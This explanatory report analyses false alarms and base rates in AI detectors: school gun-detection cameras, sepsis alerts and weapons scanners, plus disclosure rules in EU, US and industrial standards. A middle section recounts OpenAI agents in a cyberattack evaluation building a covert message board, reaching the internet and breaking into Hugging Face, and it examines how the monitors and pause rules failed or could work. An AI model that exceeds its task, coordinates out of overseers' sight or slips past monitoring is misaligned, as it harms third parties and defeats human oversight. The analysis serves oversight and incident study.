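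By these figures, about 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flagged reached the district, and fewer than four led to a call to the police. But an alert that needed no police was not always a mistake by the software, because some showed replica weapons, which it can hardly avoid flagging. And a call to the police does not prove that there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood alert, police responded to another at Parkville High, in the same district, and found no threat, according to the AI Incident Database. The Inspector General counted actionable alerts, as researchers did for the alarms in the Philadelphia hospital. The share of alerts that correctly identified a gun could be higher or lower.

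The same record can make the detector look much better if false alerts are counted per school or per camera. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day, which fits The Banner's report of "thousands" of alerts since 2023. That is about one every two weeks for each of the 165 schools. The district has reported over 7,000 cameras and the Inspector General 9,500, so each camera would average one false alert every 19 to 26 months. A salesperson could truthfully advertise that rate even though nearly every alert police received was needless.

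According to the complaint, the software gave the object at Kenwood a 90% probability of being a gun. If that is a true probability, about nine in ten alerts with that score should show guns. That is hard to reconcile with a record in which fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needs the police, even allowing for replicas, if forwarded alerts usually score about 90%. The score would then measure how closely an object resembles the guns in the software's training images, and an officer who saw "90%" on a screen would be badly misled. If scores of 90% are rare, they might mean more, but checking this would require a separate count of high-scoring alerts.

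### What an officer should do with such an alert

An officer who hears only that 99% of these alerts are false doesn't know enough to act well, because the figure combines alerts that school staff have validated with alerts they have canceled. Suppose 20 of 10,000 forwarded alerts show a real gun, and staff validate 80 alerts, 18 of which show a real gun.

| What the officer knows | Alerts | Real guns | Chance of a gun |
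|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent an alert | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Staff validated it | 80 | 18 | 23% |
| Staff canceled it | 9,920 | 2 | 0.02% |

In this example, a validated alert is over 1,000 times as likely to be real as a canceled one. The officers at Kenwood most needed to know whether their alert had been validated or canceled, and they might have found out with one radio call to the safety office.

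An unreviewed alert still deserves a response, because even a 0.2% chance of a gunman in a school is serious. However, the cost rule applies to each possible response separately, because their consequences differ. Looking at a picture takes seconds, and sending a car takes some police time. Pointing a gun at a teenager can end in a death if he runs or reaches for his phone. If police did that after every forwarded alert, they would point guns at no fewer than 99 unarmed people for every armed one. The officers could have driven to the school while a dispatcher checked the alert, which would not have delayed them if the threat had been real.

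The strongest reason to move fast is that a gunman can kill several people in the two minutes the safety staff took to review this alert. That justifies sending a police car before the review is finished. That reason did not apply here, because the review had ended 17 minutes before the police arrived.

Omnilert defends sending out so many alerts by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, as long as later checks limit the harm from false alerts. Shortly after the incident, the company said its system had "operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*. By November 2026 it was apologizing to the students and insisting that a canceled alert must stay canceled. These statements could both be accurate. The alert, the two human reviews and the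 cancellation worked roughly as intended, but the low threshold relied on canceled alerts staying canceled, and nothing enforced that.

Neighboring Baltimore City uses Evolv scanners to check what students carry through the doors of 27 high schools. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools has city* reports that about 30% of 14,000 daily entries set off an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. The share of false alerts is far higher than Omnilert's, but the harm they do also depends on how people respond. If staff can settle an alert by looking in a bag, a false one mainly causes delay and annoyance, and a scanner alert alone gives nobody a reason to draw a gun.

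Having a person review the image first does not always stop a false alarm either. ZeroEyes, another camera-based detector, also has analysts confirm each alert before anyone notifies a school. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* describes a middle school that locked down after the system mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and the analysts failed to stop the alert. The company has released little data on its error rates, and the district would not say whether the system had ever stopped a real threat.

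### Guns that the cameras did not flag

The Baltimore County figures cover only alerts, so they can't be used to calculate the hit rate, the share of guns the system detects. The best-known reported miss was at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, which also used Omnilert. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. CBS News reported that the system did not detect his hidden gun before the shooting.

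A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the system's installer in May 2026. The complaint alleges that the detector was running but failed to identify the handgun, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. No court has tested these claims yet. A school would need to know about such limits before it treated the absence of an alert as evidence that no one had a gun. For example, a camera cannot see a gun inside a jacket, and better software would not change that.

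One miss isn't enough to tell whether the system finds 10% of visible guns or 95%. To estimate the detection rate, somebody would have to carry replica guns past the cameras in different conditions and count the alerts.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI tests how well its AI models can attack computer systems. In an evaluation called ExploitGym, agents, which are models that can run commands and use software, try to exploit weaknesses in test programs inside a closed research network. OpenAI turns off some of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models can do. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, agents in these evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

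The following account comes from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, so the company is describing decisions by its own staff.

| Date | What the monitoring flagged | How staff read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A port sweep inside the research network | Part of an ExploitGym evaluation | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Trouble in a shared software service that had gone down the night before | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
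| July 19 | Unusual identity-related requests linked to the same service | Unexpected behavior by models, later traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the evaluation after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

In a port sweep, a program tries many computers to see which of them accept a connection. On June 27, responders found not only the sweep but also that agents were using the shared service, which was meant to supply software packages, as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The responders had therefore seen signs of serious trouble two weeks before the break-in.

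On July 5 they found clear proof of a compromise and responded firmly, but they treated it mainly as a weakness in the software. They blocked the known routes and reported the flaw to the service's developer. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognize how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the public internet the next day.

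In its account, OpenAI mentions no alert during the break-in. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that their own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after the third alert.

### An innocent explanation that fitted both cases

The responders' explanation on June 27 was correct but incomplete. Agents assigned to attack computers will scan networks, so most port sweeps near such an evaluation are probably as harmless as a company's nightly maintenance. But because a real intrusion could begin inside a test, OpenAI's staff had the opposite problem from NORAD's officers, who had mistaken a test for an attack.

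Tracing the sweep to ExploitGym showed where it came from, but not whether the agents had stayed within their task. An agent's attack would show up as part of the evaluation whether it was aimed at the assigned target or at something else, so the trace should hardly have changed the odds that the agents had stayed within their task.

The message board was much better evidence. Suppose that one suspicious sweep in 100 comes from agents that have gone beyond their task, so the odds are 1 to 99. Suppose also that responders would find an improvised message board in half of those cases but in only one in 200 of the rest. Finding one multiplies the odds by 100, which raises the probability that the agents went beyond their task from 1% to about 50%. These numbers are invented, but the point holds as long as well-behaved agents rarely build message boards.

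An internal team at OpenAI had already seen something similar around May 26, when it observed an agent using a message board and instances of disallowed internet access. The company does not say in its report whether the staff on call in June knew about this. If they did not, they were judging an alert without a fact that colleagues already had, like the officers at Kenwood.

Stopping a test run wastes some computing time, but staff can restart it later, so even a modest chance of trouble justified a pause. A pause on June 27 still might not have prevented the break-in. Agents in other runs had been leaving messages since May, and after staff blocked the first method in early July, agents found another within days. A pause would have helped only if staff had used it to find out why agents were communicating at all. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an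 earlier response.

### Pause unless the flag is shown to be false

OpenAI has since changed what it expects its responders to do. It is expanding a system of monitors that examine a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe flags page responders at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that a flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

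On June 27, staff in effect let the run continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. That rule could have made a large difference on July 19. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Staff actually began stopping the runs at 17:37.

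The rule might have changed the June decision, depending on what "false positive" means, which OpenAI's description does not make clear. The port sweep was real, so in the strict sense the alert was true and responders would have had to pause the run. If expected test activity also counts as a false positive, responders might have judged the alert false within 30 minutes, and the run would have continued as before. A safer version of the rule would require responders to show that the agents had touched only what their task allowed.

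How much running time the rule wastes depends on the false-alert rate. Suppose monitors examine a million runs a year, and each needless pause stops one run for four hours. The table shows the results if responders can clear 80% of false flags in time, or only half.

| Share of harmless runs flagged as severe | False flags a year | Hours lost, 80% cleared | Hours lost, 50% cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
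| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

If the rule prevents one break-in a year, it is worth having when a break-in would do more harm than losing the hours. After the July incident, OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, began rebuilding a computing cluster, and stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. This disruption must have done far more harm than losing 80 hours of a single run, and probably more than losing 800, even without counting any harm to Hugging Face. The rule would therefore be well worth having in the first two rows and probably in the third.

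In the second row, only one of about 101 flags is a real danger, so 99% are false. About the same percentage of the gun alerts a Baltimore police officer receives are false, but a four-hour pause in a computer test doesn't frighten anyone and is easy to reverse. The pause would compare less favorably if each flag stopped every evaluation at once or interrupted a large training run that is expensive to restart.

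Responders' time may run out before the computing budget does. With 10,000 false flags a year, the safety, security and research teams would be paged every 53 minutes on average, day and night. If each flag took the full half hour, they would spend more than half of every 24 hours on false ones. The rule could also produce the judgement it was meant to prevent. Responders would have an incentive to call flags false, because that is the only way to avoid a pause, and tired responders who had cleared hundreds of flags as "just an evaluation" would probably reach that conclusion sooner each time.

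### What OpenAI has disclosed about its monitors

OpenAI's report doesn't give a false-alert rate for these monitors or the number of severe flags they raise in a week, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. It does describe what the monitors and related tools would have caught. For example, in preliminary experiments, a system that reviews agents' risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested from the incident. That result doesn't show how many of the system's alerts would be false, since a monitor that flagged every action would catch all the dangerous ones.

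OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company revised the monitoring after studying the incident, so its engineers knew what to look for. A fairer test would mix incidents they had not seen with many ordinary runs, and count false pages as well as hits.

Even if the claim is right, the page would have come only a day before the break-in, whereas the earlier tool's alert on June 27 gave OpenAI two weeks. Responders correctly identified the evaluation behind the flagged activity. A more sensitive monitor would have helped them only if they had also interpreted the next alert differently.

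## What laws and standards require operators to be told

OpenAI has not published how often its monitors raise false alerts, but the law requires, or will soon require, developers of some other detectors to describe how well their products perform. This information helps an operator only if she receives it and can use it to judge an alert.

### A hospital that wants to know its own PPV

Suppose a hospital with 50,000 visits a year, 2% of which involve sepsis, buys software that warns of the condition. The developer tested the software at another hospital, where 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, and found a hit rate of 60%, a false-positive rate of 12% and a PPV of 26%. Wong and colleagues measured these three figures in Oregon for Epic's second sepsis model. If the hit rate and false-positive rate stay the same at the new hospital, the PPV will be about 9%.

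Even if the hospital knows its own base rate, it can work out this PPV only if the developer supplies the right figures.

| What the developer declares | Can the hospital work out its own PPV? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 86% | No |
| The area under the ROC curve (AUC) | No |
| PPV of 26% | Only if the developer also gives the base rate in the test |
| Hit rate of 60% and false-positive rate of 12% at the alert threshold | Yes, about 9% |

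Even the last row is only an estimate. At the false-positive rates in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, this hospital's PPV would range from 7% to 23%.

### Instructions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems that identify people by their faces. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

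*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, lists what a provider must put in the instructions. The instructions must state the level of accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of people and describe the test data. *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics.

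Neither article names a metric, so the provider of the sepsis software could apparently report any row of the table. That choice may narrow, because Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. A strict regulator could also argue that the Act already requires more. Under Article 13, systems must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a hospital cannot interpret a sepsis alert if it knows only that the software's overall accuracy is 86%.

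Providers must describe circumstances that affect accuracy, including failure conditions, but they could apparently meet this duty by naming a condition without giving the error rates under it. An operator told that "rain may reduce accuracy" would know to be careful in rain, but not whether one alert in three would then be true or, as in the earlier two-condition example, fewer than one in 500.

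### What the Act requires for the people who use the system

The instructions go to the hospital, and a nurse may never read them. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias.

A nurse could learn about automation bias and still not know whether one sepsis alert in four is true or one in 11. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, dismissing a true alert after many false ones. When only one alert in 11 is true, this mistake may be the greater danger, and a warning against trusting the software could make it more likely.

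For systems that identify people remotely, such as live face recognition, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. As with the British police's checks, a second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photographs.

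Hospitals and other deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but this duty does not cover how common sepsis is among the hospital's patients.

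Six months of logs at the example hospital would contain about 3,200 flagged visits. Staff could get a good estimate of the PPV from these by checking which patients had sepsis, but Article 26 does not require them to record whether each alert was true.

### When the EU rules apply

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

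The articles will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote face recognition. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The sepsis software would probably fall under the later date.

Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed. A private hospital could therefore buy sepsis software in 2029 and have no right under the Act to instructions that state its accuracy.

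The amendments may also reduce what medical-device makers have to disclose under the Act. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it can then limit duties under the Act, including those in Articles 13 to 15. The effect depends on whether the Commission treats a general requirement for clear instructions as equivalent to a duty to state accuracy.

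The EU also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organizations previously had to ensure that staff who use AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support it, and the EU specifies that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could comply by offering a course, even if its nurses still confused the hit rate with the PPV.

### The American rule on health-record software

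The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification program for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) revised the certification criteria for software that supports clinical decisions. The revised criteria cover predictive tools, which use patterns in training data to predict or classify cases, as the sepsis model does. Developers who included such tools had to give users technical performance information, called source attributes, so that users could judge whether a tool was fair, valid and effective (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Developers had to comply from December 31, 2024 (JD Supra,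 *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*).

The source attributes included measures of validity and fairness in both test data and local data. The local measures would have been the most useful to the example hospital. But ONC let developers choose the measures and mark the local entries as unavailable, so a developer could comply by supplying an AUC, from which the hospital could not have worked out its PPV.

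ONC has since withdrawn these requirements. It published its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28, just under two years after developers first had to comply with the old one. It removes every source-attribute requirement and the risk-management requirements for predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14.

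Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the proposed change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some support, since experiments that disclosed a single error rate found no improvement in detection. But a hospital analyst could also have read the error rates, used them to choose a threshold, and then told bedside nurses what share of alerts to expect to be true. Without the source attributes, the analyst has to get the error rates from the developer or measure them.

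Developers may still have to disclose some of this information under customer contracts, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements or nondiscrimination laws, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A hospital could require a developer to disclose error rates at a stated threshold as a condition of purchase, though a small hospital may lack the bargaining power.

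### The FDA's position on AI devices

The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its most detailed advice on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft that includes an appendix on transparency and an example of a model card (a short summary of a model and its performance). The draft is explicitly nonbinding. In early 2026 the final version was on the FDA's "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May.

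A developer who followed the model-card format might give the example hospital the error rates it needs, but the draft does not require this. General labeling law already requires device makers to provide directions for use and warnings, but not a hit rate and a false-positive rate for every AI device. The FDA can set stricter conditions for particular types of device.

Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how much developers should tell these professionals about the algorithm. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* interprets the new version as less demanding, with more emphasis on the most relevant information and on avoiding overload. A short document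 could serve a nurse better than a long one if it included the PPV and the base rate behind it, but a developer could also leave out the error rates.

The FDA has a more specific system for updates, in which a manufacturer can get approval in advance for planned changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. These plans include requirements for performance and for labeling or notification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Such a notice would help an operator most if it included the new error rates.

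### Limits on alarms in industrial plants

For refineries, power stations and chemical plants, the American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover how engineers should design, review and maintain alarms. Neither is a law, though a regulator or contract may require a plant to follow one. Both standards recommend limits on the average number of alarms that reach one operator.

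| Period | Likely to be acceptable | Most an operator can manage |
|---|---|---|
| Day | About 150 | About 300 |
| Hour | About 6 | About 12 |
| Ten minutes | About 1 | About 2 |

The standards also define a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and floods should occur less than about 1% of the time. The San Francisco monitors sounded 187 times a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear 374 alarms a day, which is above the standards' manageable limit for a control-room operator.

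These limits concern the operator's workload, not whether the alarms are true. The example hospital's sepsis software flags about 18 visits a day, which would be far below the limit whether 9% or 90% of the flags were true. An operator can't work out the PPV of her plant's alarms just from knowing that the plant meets the limits.

A plant can also meet the limits by missing more dangers. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 on the earlier detector with a d-prime of 3 would cut its alerts by 92%, but the detector would then miss half of the dangers. The change would look like an improvement if the plant counted only alarms. The standards should discourage this, because they require engineers to review and document changes to alarm settings.

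The standards also require engineers to justify each alarm by recording its likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, and what the operator should do. Under both standards, a signal that needs no response should not be an alarm. Heart monitors that followed this principle would not have beeped 4,361 times in a month for a harmless rhythm. An operator who knows an alarm's purpose still can't be sure it is true this time, but she may have a better idea of which gauge to check.

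### Who has to measure the local base rate

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to measure how common the danger is where the detector is used. A developer can't easily measure this for every customer, and the EU Act doesn't mention it among deployers' duties. HTI-1 came closest by including entries for local data, but developers could leave them blank.

The example hospital could feasibly measure its base rate. If staff reviewed the records of 2,000 randomly chosen visits and found 40 cases of sepsis, they could be fairly confident that the base rate was between 1.4% and 2.6%. The PPV would then be between about 7% and 12%, assuming the developer's error rates held at this hospital.

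Staff could get a similar answer by checking 200 randomly chosen visits that the software flagged. If 18 of those patients had sepsis, the PPV would probably be between 5% and 13%. This takes a tenth of the work and doesn't require the base rate or the developer's error rates. Operators could therefore learn more about the PPV from a rule that made deployers check a sample of their alerts than from one that made developers publish test results.

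Checking flagged visits would not show how many cases the software missed. At this hospital, only about nine in every 1,000 unflagged visits would involve sepsis, so staff who reviewed 200 of them would probably find only one or two cases. They would have to review thousands to estimate the hit rate with any precision, which is a good reason to require developers to measure and publish it.
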